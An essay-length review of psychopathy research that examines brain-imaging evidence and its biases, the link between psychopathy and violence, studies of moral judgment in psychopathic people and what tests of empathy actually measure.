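*Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (Deming and Koenigs, 2020) pooled 25 studies of brain activity during tasks. The smallest had 12 participants, the largest had 245, and half had 46 or fewer. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that a study needs 92 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.284, the average they found between psychopathy and dangerousness. Only five of the 25 brain studies were that large. With 46 people, the chance of detecting a correlation of that size is about 48%.

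Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do detect. With 46 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.29 to count as statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.15, most studies of this size will miss it, and those that find it will report a correlation about twice as large or more. If journals prefer to publish positive results, readers will mainly see the exaggerated ones.

Null results can also be lost when scientists summarise published work. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) collected 38 studies that had used scans to look for differences in the structure of psychopaths' brains. The studies reported 791 comparisons, of which 64% were null, meaning they showed no statistically significant difference. The paper also examined 45 reviews of this research and found that only 9% of the 1,001 results they mentioned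 were null.

One of the 38 studies shows how this can happen. It examined the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, slice by slice. Of its 40 comparisons, 38 were null and two were positive. A later review that covered only this study mentioned only the two positive results. It reported both accurately, but its readers would have thought the evidence was much more consistent than it was. Larsen's *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* also reports that about 70% of structural results for the amygdala, which is central to several theories of psychopathy, are null, compared with fewer than 3% of those mentioned in reviews.

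Larsen concludes that no reliable evidence connects psychopathy, as the checklist identifies it, with any brain abnormality. The counts alone do not prove this. If psychopathy had nothing to do with the brain, and researchers had reported every test they ran, about 5% of the comparisons would have been positive by chance, or fewer after the corrections that many studies used. Instead, 36% were positive, and the figure is still 32% without the single study that supplied 130 of the 284 positive results. Selective publication and flexible analysis could explain much of the excess, and so could drugs and head injuries. Null results from small studies are also poor evidence of no difference. Larsen's better argument is that the positive results often point in opposite directions.

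### The amygdala dispute

Many researchers have thought that psychopaths have an underactive amygdala, which would help explain why they show so little fear and respond so little to other people's distress. An earlier meta-analysis by Timm Poeppl and colleagues supported this view. But Deming and Koenigs found that, across a variety of tasks, people with more psychopathic traits had more activity in a region that included the right amygdala, and in a part of the frontal cortex where Poeppl's group had found less. They replicated none of the earlier findings.

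Deming and Koenigs trace some of the disagreement to statistics. They say the earlier method counted every peak of activity a study reported, so a study with many peaks could outweigh several others. In their own collection, for example, one study in which 46 people watched hands interacting supplied 109 of the 460 peaks. Deming and Koenigs instead treated each comparison as a unit and gave larger studies more weight. They also separated results about overall psychopathy from results about particular traits, which they say the earlier team had mixed together.

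They included only studies of the whole brain, which excluded 68 studies of regions chosen in advance. Much of the evidence for an underactive amygdala comes from such studies. Researchers who look in one place are more likely to detect a weak effect there, but may also be more likely to mistake noise for an effect. The 25 remaining studies covered activities as different as lying, judging moral questions and looking at pictures of drugs. The amygdala has several parts and does several jobs, so it could be underactive in one task and overactive in another.

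A year later, *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* (Lenzen, Donges and colleagues, 2021) reported replicating the earlier general effects, including the one in the amygdala. Poeppl was also on this team, which described its findings as preliminary. Larsen said on the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains that Deming later reviewed the amygdala research systematically and found mostly null results. A philosopher who argues that psychopaths lack some moral capacity because their amygdalae do not respond is therefore relying on a claim that specialists have not established.

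### The case against the diagnosis

Many philosophers have relied on such findings anyway, arguing that they show serious impairments in the abilities that underlie moral reasoning, and that we should therefore not hold psychopaths morally responsible for what they do. Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths went back to the studies for *Philosophers On Psychopaths* (2017) and concluded that this view of the data is mistaken. Their later work suggests how a careful reader could be misled by reviews. In reviews of brain structure, one result in eleven is null, when the true share is nearly two in three. According to *Narrative approaches to the morality of persons with antisocial personalities* (2025), many writers now agree that laboratory research has not settled whether psychopaths understand morality well enough to be responsible.

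In 2020 Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths extended the criticism to the belief that psychopaths are exceptionally dangerous, which they thought was based more on clinical lore than on evidence. By Larsen's own summary, his 2025 book *Psychopathy Unmasked* reviews research from 1980 to 2024 on the main claims about psychopaths: that they are extraordinarily dangerous, that treatment does not help them, that they have a moral deficit, that their brains are abnormal, and that scientists have a good explanation of the condition. Larsen thinks research has refuted these claims or failed to support them. He calls psychopathy a "zombie idea" because it still attracts researchers although the evidence does not support it.

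Doubts about whether treatment helps psychopaths go back to a 1992 study of a Canadian institution, whose former patients reoffended faster and more violently than a comparison group. But staff there had stripped patients naked, confined them in a closet for days and given them hallucinogens. The study is evidence about the effects of that treatment, but it provides little evidence about whether ordinary therapy can help a psychopath.

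Larsen also argues that a checklist can select people without measuring anything in them. A school could rate its pupils for being "hippies" and reliably pick out the same ones each year without discovering an abnormal kind of mind. He compares psychopathy with multiple personality disorder, which psychiatrists once accepted and Cleckley also helped to popularise. He thinks a modern reader of Cleckley's case histories would see traumatised veterans, addicts and women who broke the social rules of their time.

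If Larsen is right about those patients, Cleckley's portrait loses much of its authority, but Larsen could still be wrong about people whom clinicians have diagnosed since. He also says that nobody has ever documented a clear case of someone who fits all the common descriptions of a psychopath. That standard is demanding, and Maibom, who thinks that psychopaths usually have reduced capacities rather than none, would not expect anyone to meet it. Larsen replies that everyone has gaps in their empathy, so a difference of degree is no reason to consider psychopaths abnormal. But a difference of degree can matter, as it does between poor eyesight and good.

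### Violence and the clinicians' reply

The best statistical case for taking psychopathy seriously is its link with dangerous behaviour. In an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews), Gillespie and colleagues found 33 reviews and combined results from ten of them, covering about 77,000 people. The average correlation between psychopathy and dangerous behaviour was 0.284. They consider this large enough to be useful and call psychopathy one of the strongest predictors of dangerousness among psychological disorders.

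Larsen says on Big Brains that if we compared a group of psychopathic former prisoners with a non-psychopathic group five years after release, and everyone who had reoffended wore a red T-shirt, an onlooker could not tell which group had more red. The umbrella review suggests otherwise. Suppose each group has 100 people and half of the 200 reoffend. A correlation of 0.21, the average for clinicians' ratings, would put about 60 red shirts in the psychopathic group and 40 in the other, a difference most onlookers would notice. The real difference might be smaller, because the 0.21 covers several kinds of dangerous behaviour, and clinicians sometimes used the same files to score both the checklist and the outcome.

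About 90% of the variation among the pooled results reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average of 0.284 does not describe a single relationship that holds everywhere. The umbrella review rated 21 of the 33 reviews as low in quality and only three as high, although excluding the low-quality results barely changed the average. More importantly for questions about value, it had too little information to separate the effects of callous traits from those of an impulsive, criminal lifestyle. Criminal history alone predicts violence and reoffending with correlations of about 0.20 to 0.30. The umbrella review therefore gives good evidence that high scorers are more dangerous than low scorers, but almost none that this is because they lack concern.

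Clinicians have other objections to Larsen. Henry Richards, a forensic psychologist, told The Marshall Project that Larsen passes over a lot of nuance and that many researchers already think psychopathy is treatable. He also said that Larsen has no convincing alternative explanation of why a small number of people commit so many crimes. That is a fair objection, but psychopathy isn't the right explanation just because Larsen lacks a better one, and frequent offenders may offend for different reasons. Larsen says that most of the colleagues he has heard from consider his conclusions obvious. He and Richards are both giving informal impressions, which can't replace a survey of the field.

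### Inferences that survive without the diagnosis

Larsen may be right that psychopathy is not a single condition, even if callousness, fearlessness and impulsivity are real traits that vary from person to person. Psychopathy might be like dropsy, which physicians no longer regard as a disease, although the swelling they used to call dropsy is real and has several causes.

Any argument that begins "psychopaths lack X" would then be doubtful, because the people with the diagnosis would have too little in common. The problem also affects the courts. As The Brains Blog's *European Journal of Analytic Philosophy Symposium* explains, Anneli Jefferson and Katrina Sifferd argue that psychopathy is too mixed a category for the diagnosis to show that someone is legally insane. Maibom is sympathetic, but worries that the same reasoning would prevent a court from treating any mental illness even as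 supporting evidence. One answer is to use the diagnosis only as a reason to examine what a particular defendant could understand and control at the time of the offence.

Arguments about a single trait would still hold up if researchers measured that trait directly. A psychologist could measure how strongly people respond to others' distress and test whether the less responsive ones judge harmful acts differently. She would not need to decide who was a psychopath, and she could include people who had never been to prison. Finding the same pattern in anxious and calm people would also give some protection against the averaging problem, though the evidence would still be only correlational.

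Someone who makes moral judgments without any concern for others would be a counterexample whatever his score on Hare's checklist, which also measures traits such as charm, impulsivity and dishonesty. But showing that he lacked this concern would take more evidence than an interview and a criminal record.

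## Do people with psychopathy judge right and wrong as others do?

Psychologists have asked psychopathic people which acts are wrong, how wrong they are, and why. They wanted to find out whether people like Cleckley's patients fail to see what matters to others, or see it and do not care. If psychopathic people answer much as other people do, ignorance of right and wrong probably doesn't explain their behavior.

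### Blair's experiment

The first influential experiment used a test that psychologists had designed for children. Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* describes how Elliot Turiel and his collaborators asked children whether it would be all right to hit another child, or to wear pyjamas to school, if there were no rule against it. Most children said that hitting would still be wrong, but that wearing pyjamas would be more acceptable without the rule. One five-year-old boy thought a child could go naked on a warm day if the school allowed it, but that hitting would be wrong at any school because it hurts.

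The moral/conventional task tests whether people distinguish moral transgressions, such as hitting, from conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas. Levy (2014) reports in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three reliably tell the two apart. Turiel thought that people regard moral transgressions as more serious, wrong everywhere and whatever an authority says, and wrong because they harm someone or treat someone unfairly.

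In 1995 James Blair gave the moral/conventional task to twenty patients in British psychiatric hospitals, ten of whom were psychopaths. He favoured the theory that people learn that hitting is wrong in itself because they respond to the victim's distress. A person who lacks that response would know hitting only as something the rules forbid, like talking in class, and should therefore accept it once the rule is gone. The psychopathic patients did treat the two kinds of transgression alike, but they judged both to be wrong even without a rule.

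| | Is hitting all right if an authority allows it? | Is talking in class all right if an authority allows it? |
|---|---|---|
| Most people | No | Yes |
| What the theory would predict for psychopaths | Yes | Yes |
| What Blair's psychopathic patients tended to say | No | No |

Blair wrote that Turiel's theory would have to explain this by supposing that "the psychopath has not constructed the moral domain", either because the normal learning process had failed or because he had missed the experiences it needs. Blair instead proposed a defect in the mechanism that normally holds people back from violence. But someone who knew the difference could give the same answers. A patient who hopes to leave a secure hospital has a good reason to sound strict, and calling everything wrong is the easiest way to do it. With only ten psychopaths in the study, a few such patients could have produced the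 whole result.

### A test that is harder to fake

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that strictness would no longer help. They made 109 prisoners with a wide range of psychopathy scores, along with healthy people outside prison, choose between the two categories. Suppose a prisoner is given a list of sixteen acts and told to pick the eight that would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. He can't make a good impression by picking all sixteen, and unless he knows the difference, only about half of his picks will be right.

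The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they performed. Their scores on some facets of the checklist did, and so did IQ, which has nothing to do with psychopathy. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. They were right not to claim that psychopaths do know, because a study of 109 people will often miss a correlation smaller than about 0.27.

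In 2014, the same team pointed out that the task did not separate what a person thinks is wrong from what he knows society condemns. A prisoner may know that most people condemn insurance fraud but see nothing wrong with it himself. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment in which researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found certain acts acceptable, and asked others whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits differed from others only in how well they understood society's standards, their traits should have been related to both sets of answers in the same way. The results suggested that participants with more psychopathic traits differed both in their understanding of society's standards and in their own standards.

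### Killing one to save five

Another line of research uses dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find flipping the switch more acceptable, though the number of deaths is the same. Psychologists call a willingness to kill the one "utilitarian", after the moral theory that judges acts by their consequences. Many think people are reluctant to push because they have an emotional aversion to hurting someone directly. If so, psychopaths should be more willing to push, since they presumably feel less of that aversion.

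Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, put 21 such dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions, all in the Netherlands. All three groups were more willing to act when the harm was impersonal, like flipping a switch, than when it was personal, like pushing the man. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups' answers. The men also took a stressful test, during which the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopathic offenders. Since the psychopathic offenders had apparently given ordinary moral answers despite this weak stress response, the researchers concluded that emotion is not necessary for judging moral dilemmas, and that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care.

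The study gives limited support to either half of that conclusion. If psychopaths differed from other men by a third of a standard deviation, a comparison of 14 men with 35 would miss the difference more than 80% of the time. On average, the psychopaths were more willing to act in eight of the eleven personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, and in four of those the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points, but the answers varied too much to rule out chance. The paper's description of the group is also inconsistent. Everyone in it supposedly scored at least 26 on Hare's checklist, but the paper gives the group's average as 27.08 and its standard deviation as 8.61. With that average and scores between 26 and 40, the standard deviation could not be much above 4.

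The wording of the question also matters, because the men were asked what they would do ("Would you...?"), not what they thought was right. If we take their answers at face value, the psychopaths' choices were as scrupulous as everyone else's, which hardly suggests that they don't care. The evidence that they don't care came from their diagnosis and criminal convictions, not from the dilemmas.

A 2012 study of American prisoners by Michael Koenigs and colleagues had a different result. The psychopathic prisoners were more willing than the others to sacrifice someone in impersonal dilemmas. In personal dilemmas, the effect was stronger among psychopaths with low anxiety than among anxious ones, so a study that combined the two groups could easily find no effect.

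### How large is the average difference?

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Pooling small studies that disagree usually gives a better estimate than choosing between them. Some of the studies used dilemmas like the trolley problem, which the paper classes as tests of moral decision-making. Others tested moral reasoning with methods based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. In Kohlberg's most famous story, a man can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Whether or not participants think he should steal it, they score low if they care mainly about whether he will go to prison and high if they appeal to a general principle such as the value of life.

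Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions, which here meant utilitarian ones, and at 0.10 with less advanced reasoning. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that the measures have in common, about 2.6% and 1%. If 200 people were divided into the hundred with more psychopathic traits and the hundred with fewer, about 55 of the first hundred would give more utilitarian answers than the typical participant, compared with 45 of the second. For less advanced reasoning, the numbers would be about 53 and 47. The paper's summary lists both correlations as statistically significant, but its results section shows that the one for reasoning is not.

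Even these small averages may be too high. Published studies had an average correlation of 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017), in *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, also warn that the checklist's items on past misconduct can make psychopathy look more like a moral deficit than it is.

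Unreliable tests push the averages the other way, because they make correlations look weaker. The 2017 study gave 191 students a set of dilemmas and found no consistent link between their answers and psychopathic traits. But the students' answers to different dilemmas were barely consistent with one another. For the impersonal dilemmas, a standard measure of reliability was 0.34 out of a maximum of 1. With reliability that low, and a psychopathy scale as reliable as the one in the study, a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as about 0.17. The students who described themselves as selfish and manipulative did reason somewhat less by general principle on the Kohlberg test, with a correlation of -0.29.

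The average also hides large differences between results. About 85% of the variation between the pooled results reflected real differences rather than chance. Even within one 2015 paper, four samples had correlations of 0.29, 0.22, -0.05 and -0.33. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a 2021 study, suggests that earlier studies may conflict because the traits that make up psychopathy have opposite effects. It found that the four facets of Hare's checklist were related to moral decisions in contrasting ways, so two groups with the same total scores could answer quite differently.

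It is also unclear whether a utilitarian answer shows a moral deficit. Someone might push the man because he cares about the five people on the track, or because he doesn't much mind killing one. Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro found a correlation of 0.38 between psychopathic traits and utilitarian answers among students, but warned that the more psychopathic students might have selfish motives for choices that look utilitarian. Their answers may be better evidence of which act repels them than of what they can understand.

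The pooled results do count against the belief that psychopaths are very bad at moral judgment. Larsen draws the same conclusion and thinks it undermines theories that an emotional impairment causes wholesale moral abnormalities in psychopaths. But fewer than a tenth of the participants were offenders or psychiatric patients, so the averages mostly describe people with mild traits and could miss a failure that appears only in severe cases.

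### What psychopathic people count as morally relevant

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld separately analyzed data from 4,294 people in nine samples who had filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Respondents rate how relevant considerations of harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of -0.26), fairness (-0.17), purity (-0.15) and authority (-0.14). The correlation for loyalty was too small to be reliable.

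Harm has the strongest correlation with psychopathy of the five, at -0.26, so the two share about 7% of their variation. In an earlier prison study, *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) gave the questionnaire to 222 men. Those with higher checklist scores supported harm prevention and fairness less, but did not differ on the other three.

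In the pooled data, the correlation for harm was not reliably stronger than the others, so people with high psychopathy scores may take less interest in moral considerations of every kind, rather than lacking only concern for victims. The result is also partly circular, because callousness is one of the traits that raise a person's score.

A person can give less weight to harm and still understand it. Marshall and colleagues compare the five moral foundations to taste buds, because preferring salty food to sweet doesn't mean a person's tongue is defective. The comparison fits purity better than harm. Two people can reasonably disagree about whether throwing away a Bible is wrong, but someone who thinks a child's pain has no bearing on whether to hit her has missed a reason not to do it.

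### Fear and accidents

Other studies have looked for particular judgments on which psychopathic people differ. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) thought that earlier research should have asked about causing fear rather than physical harm. Someone asked about pushing a man off a bridge can know that injuring people is wrong without imagining how frightened the man would be. Cardinale and Marsh mention a sex offender who was asked in prison why he had not empathised with his victims. He replied that he knew they were frightened but did not really understand it, since he had been frightened himself and had not found it unpleasant.

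In the first study, 40 people from a university and the surrounding area judged how acceptable it would be to say various things to someone. Some of the remarks were frightening ("You better watch your back"), while others would cause anger, disgust, sadness or happiness. People with more psychopathic traits found the frightening remarks more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.35, but their ratings of harm on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire were not reliably lower. People who said a threat would not frighten them also found it more acceptable to threaten others, and this accounted statistically for part of the link with psychopathy.

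With so few people, the true correlation for fear could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.60. The two tests also differed in format as well as subject, because one used remarks in conversation and the other used abstract principles. Cardinale and Marsh therefore wrote eight new scenarios, each with four versions in which the victim was physically harmed, frightened, both or neither. They report that across their studies, psychopathic traits affected judgments about causing fear but had little effect on judgments about causing physical harm. In their last study, the judgments about fear also predicted how much people used aggression to get what they wanted.

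The contrast with physical harm is less well supported than the result for fear. In the pooled analysis of thousands of people, those with psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm, and a study of 40 could easily have missed that effect. Cardinale and Marsh say that their first study does not refute earlier evidence of this kind.

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopathic offenders with 25 other offenders and found that the psychopathic group was more willing to excuse people who had caused harm by accident. Suppose a woman puts poison in a friend's coffee because she believes it is sugar, and the friend dies. Judged only by what she meant to do, she has done nothing wrong, but most people hesitate to say so because the friend is dead. The psychopathic offenders seem to have hesitated less. This suggests that the harm to the victim counts for less in their judgments.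 It is not evidence that they cannot tell right from wrong, since many moral philosophers would say that theirs is the better verdict.

### Judging and choosing

If psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care, they should differ from others more in what they choose than in what they judge. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, tested this by asking 102 French students two questions about each moral dilemma. In one dilemma, deadly fumes are spreading towards 53 hospital patients, and the ventilation system could divert the fumes to a room where a single patient is asleep. The students said whether it was acceptable to divert the fumes and whether they would do it.

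Students with more psychopathic traits were no more likely than others to call the sacrifice acceptable, but they were somewhat more likely to say they would make it. The odds of saying so were about 21% higher for every ten extra points on the psychopathy questionnaire. The emotional and interpersonal traits accounted for this difference, not the impulsive ones.

This is the pattern we would expect if psychopathic traits weaken the link between judging and doing, but the evidence is slight. The effect on choice only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers did not test directly whether it was larger than the effect on judgment. Ninety-one of the students were women, none had been chosen for being callous, and the choices were hypothetical. It is also odd that the choice was to kill one stranger to save 53 others, because we would expect someone who judges an act wrong but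 doesn't care to do it for his own benefit.

Tassy and colleagues also suggest that earlier studies disagreed because they worded the question differently. They say that psychopaths gave normal answers in the Dutch study by Cima and colleagues because it asked whether the act was moral. But Cima and colleagues report asking "Would you...?", which is the kind of question that psychopaths are supposed to answer differently.

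Research on juvenile offenders, described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), found broader abnormalities in moral reasoning than those usually found in adults with psychopathic traits. The researchers suggest that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that adults may get better at giving the answers people want. If the second explanation is right, the ordinary answers of adult psychopaths would be poor evidence of what they think. However, in the only two adolescent samples in the pooled analysis, more psychopathic teenagers gave more conventional or more advanced answers.

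### What does the moral/conventional task measure?

All this assumes that the tests measure a person's grasp of morality, which critics have doubted most about the moral/conventional task. In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked adults about harm in settings less familiar than a school playground. Many said that it would be wrong for a ship's officer to whip a sailor today, but that it could have been acceptable 300 years ago, when whipping was an ordinary punishment at sea. Contrary to Turiel's theory, they treated the wrongness of a serious harm as dependent on time and custom. Defenders of the task could reply that these people imagined a ship where order and everyone's survival depended on harsh discipline. Even so, ordinary adults do not always give the answers counted as normal on the task.

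Sackris adds that the evidence for the distinction is partly circular. Turiel took his list of what makes a norm moral from well-known philosophers, and found the same features in children's answers. Philosophers then cited Turiel as scientific evidence for what they already believed. Sackris doubts that moral judgment is a distinct kind of judgment, and thinks how seriously we take a norm depends more on the circumstances than on its content. For example, wearing pyjamas to class breaks a convention, but if a man wore them to his mother's funeral, his family might well think he had wronged her.

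Sackris counts about 1,830 citations of Blair's 1995 article, which many philosophers have taken to show that psychopaths cannot make real moral judgments. If the critics are right that the task does not measure moral understanding, the article does not show this, and the forced-choice study does not show that the prisoners who passed had moral understanding. The study does show that they could sort acts as other people do, which is enough to refute the claim that psychopaths cannot.

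Knowing right from wrong can mean more than sorting acts correctly. A man may know that a woman has refused him and that everyone condemns what he is about to do, and still not see her refusal as a reason to stop. Sinnott-Armstrong took part in the forced-choice research, yet in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* he calls psychopathy "a disorder of moral appreciation". This is consistent with the forced-choice results if appreciation means seeing that her refusal matters, not just knowing that other people think so. No test described here measures appreciation in this sense, though a person who lacked it would look roughly like someone who gives less weight to harm and fear.

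### Can someone judge an act wrong and be unmoved?

If psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care, they seem to refute motivational internalism, the philosophical view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is necessarily at least somewhat motivated not to do it. Externalists, who reject this view, think the motivation comes from something else, such as wanting to be a good person, which someone could lack. Psychopaths seem to be such people. One man who sincerely said that it is wrong to steal a pensioner's savings, yet felt no reluctance to do it, would be enough to refute internalism, because internalists think such a man is impossible.

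To use a psychopathic thief as a counterexample to internalism, externalists have to show that he judges the theft wrong, that his judgment is sincere, and that he has no motivation at all to refrain. The research best supports the first claim, since psychopathic people mostly classify acts as right or wrong the way others do.

Sincerity is harder to establish, and even the best experiment, the forced-choice task, does not help. The task is hard to fake because it has correct answers, and a prisoner who wants to look good has to give them. For the same reason, it cannot show whether he believes them, just as an atheist could correctly identify what Catholics consider a sin without sharing their beliefs.

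Externalists also have trouble showing that a psychopath has no motivation to do right. Internalists claim only that a moral judgment carries some motivational weight, which other desires can outweigh. If a thief's reluctance has a strength of 5 and his desire for the money a strength of 40, he will steal. His criminal record therefore does not show that he had no motivation to do right. Maibom's point that psychopaths usually have reduced capacities applies here too. If most of them feel a little reluctance, they are not counterexamples to internalism, however good their moral judgment is.

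Internalists more often reply that psychopaths do not make genuine moral judgments. In 1994 the philosopher Michael Smith imagined a person, blind from birth, who can name the colours of things because a machine lets her feel on her skin what kind of light they reflect. She is always right, but many people would say that she doesn't fully grasp what "red" means. Smith thought that someone who calls acts wrong but is never moved by it may likewise have learned to apply the word without learning what it means. Cleckley made much the same point when he compared his patient to a colour-blind man.

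This reply risks being circular. If an internalist's only reason for denying that psychopaths make genuine moral judgments is that their judgments do not move them, then no evidence could count against internalism, because anyone who judged without being moved would be disqualified. Externalists can make the opposite mistake if they assume that anyone who gives the right answers must be making moral judgments. To settle the matter without begging the question, we need a way of recognising a moral judgment that does not depend on motivation.

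In 2016, Victor Kumar proposed a standard for what counts as moral judgment. He treats moral judgment as something for science to identify by its typical features, as chemists identified gold, and he takes those features largely from research on the moral/conventional distinction. By this standard, he argues, psychopaths' capacity for moral judgment is impaired but not absent, so they are not clear counterexamples to internalism. Kumar does not think this vindicates internalism, because the theory does not explain why their judgment is impaired.

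Kumar's approach avoids the circularity, but it relies on the task whose results are most disputed. If the forced-choice results are correct, psychopaths may have most of the capacity he thinks is impaired. The task was also never a good way to identify moral judgments, if Kelly and Sackris are right. Kumar's suggestion that the capacity comes in degrees could still lead to a better test. Researchers could measure, in the same people, how ordinary their moral judgments are and how reluctant they are to do what they call wrong. If people whose judgment was normal in every respect varied widely in reluctance, and some had almost none, it would be hard to insist that moral judgment itself motivates people.

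Many internalists can fall back on a weaker claim that such a test would not refute. In Smith's version, a person who judges an act wrong will be motivated to avoid it unless he is irrational, as a depressed man may be when he sees that he should get up but has no inclination to. A psychopath who is unmoved by his moral judgments refutes this version only if he is otherwise rational. The same reply applies to a separate argument against internalism, based on patients with frontal lobe damage.

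## Do people with psychopathy lack empathy?

When a psychopathic man calls an act wrong and does it anyway, the usual explanation is that he lacks empathy. Hare's checklist includes lack of empathy as a trait, but its score for that trait records only a rater's impression. More direct tests of empathy have given much less consistent results, partly because they measure different things.

### What the tests record

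| Test | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How sympathetic people say they are | They may lie, or not know themselves |
| Skin conductance | How much people sweat while watching someone in distress | Fear and stress make people sweat whether or not they care |
| Startle | How strongly people react to a sudden noise while looking at a picture | Fear strengthens the reaction, but sympathy may not |
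| Naming emotions | Whether people can tell what someone feels | A person can recognise fear and not mind it |
| Brain scan | Activity in regions that also respond to one's own pain | The same regions respond to other striking events |

The skin and startle tests have given the most consistent results. Psychopathic people usually respond less than others to the sight of someone in distress. Maibom objects that these tests measure stress or fear in the observer, which psychologists call personal distress. Empathic concern is a warm feeling directed at the other person, and nobody has shown that it increases sweating.

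Suppose two people come across a car crash. One sweats, feels sick and drives on because he can't bear to look. The other, an off-duty paramedic, stays calm and holds the driver's hand until help comes. If we measured empathy with a skin sensor, the first would score higher. *Specification of Change Mechanisms in Pregnant Smokers for Malleable Target Identification* describes a model in which sharing someone's pain can lead either to concern and a wish to help or to personal distress and a wish to get away, depending on how well the observer regulates the feeling.

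Brain scans are similarly hard to interpret. Many studies look at the anterior insula, which is active when people are in pain and when they see others in pain. But *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety, Chen and colleagues, 2013) points out that the network this region belongs to seems to respond to striking events of any kind. A weak response could therefore mean that another person's injury did not stand out much to the viewer, rather than that the viewer did not care about it.

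Personal distress may still contribute to concern for others. Decety and his colleagues think that being stirred by other people's distress helps to create the motivation to care for them, and that this begins in early childhood. If they are right, a child who is hardly stirred might grow up with little concern. But measuring how much adults' palms sweat can't confirm this, because it is a claim about development.

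Of these tests, only questionnaires include direct questions about concern. Maibom counts at least four studies in which psychopathic people reported ordinary levels of concern, and one in which only secondary psychopaths reported less. Psychologists tend to dismiss reports of ordinary concern as lies, but Maibom suggests that some of these people may not understand what empathy is, and so may not know that they have less of it than most people.

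*Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, did find a difference. In it, 804 American prisoners completed two seven-item scales. The 178 men who scored at least 30 on Hare's checklist reported less concern for unfortunate people than the 289 who scored 20 or less. They also reported being less inclined to see things from other people's point of view, but that difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for concern.

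Prisoners have reason to seem kind, so dishonesty would be more likely to hide this result than to produce it. However, the result is partly circular, because callousness also raises a man's checklist score. Radecki and colleagues add that people's reports of their own empathy may not match their performance on tests of it.

### Watching freely and trying to feel

In 2013 Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers, Valeria Gazzola and their colleagues published an experiment comparing 18 male psychopathic offenders with 26 other people. The Dutch justice system let them bring the offenders from secure institutions to a scanner in Groningen. Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013) describes the experiment's three parts.

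In the first part, everyone watched short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers told them to watch as they would a favourite film. In the second part, the researchers showed them the same clips and asked them to empathise with one of the people and try to feel what that person was feeling. In the third, an experimenter touched the participants' own hands in similar ways, including slapping them, to find out which brain regions each person used when experiencing the touch himself.

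While watching freely, the psychopathic offenders had less activity than the others in the brain regions involved in their own actions, sensations and emotions. When they tried to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. Gazzola concluded that psychopathy might involve "a reduced propensity to empathize, paired with a preserved capacity" to do so when required.

The experiment was ingenious but small. With 18 offenders and 26 controls, it could easily have missed a moderate difference that remained after participants were told to empathise. Free viewing also had to come first, because people can't forget an instruction to empathise. If seeing the clips a second time dulled the controls' responses more than the offenders', that would have narrowed the gap too. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review, calls the interpretation "somewhat speculative" because the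 evidence was purely neural. The researchers didn't check whether the offenders felt anything for the person whose hand was slapped.

Decety and his colleagues also gave instructions in their study of 121 American prisoners. They showed the men photographs of hands and feet in everyday accidents, such as a finger caught in a door, along with similar pictures in which nothing hurt. Before some blocks of pictures, the men read an instruction to imagine these things happening to themselves, and before others, to someone else.

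When they imagined themselves in pain, the 37 men who scored 30 or more on the checklist had a normal response, and their anterior insula was more active than that of the 40 lowest scorers. When they imagined someone else in pain, it was less active than that of the lowest scorers. In that condition, men with higher Factor 1 scores also had weaker responses in the insula and the amygdala. The correlations were about -0.27 and -0.26, so Factor 1 scores accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in each region's response.

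The two experiments gave people different tasks. A person can imagine an accident happening to someone else without emotion. Meffert's group asked people to feel what the other person felt, and a natural way to do that is to imagine that the hand is your own. Decety's experiment suggests that psychopathic people respond strongly when they do this. Both results would make sense if psychopathic people can represent pain vividly when they think of it as their own, but knowing that someone else is in pain is not enough to make them do so. In another study, in 2015, Decety and other colleagues asked psychopathic people to share the feelings of either the victim or the perpetrator of a violent act, and found normal activity in the insula.

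This explanation weakens the claim that psychopathic people have a hidden capacity for empathy, because a man who imagines his own hand being slapped may wince without feeling sorry for the person in the film.

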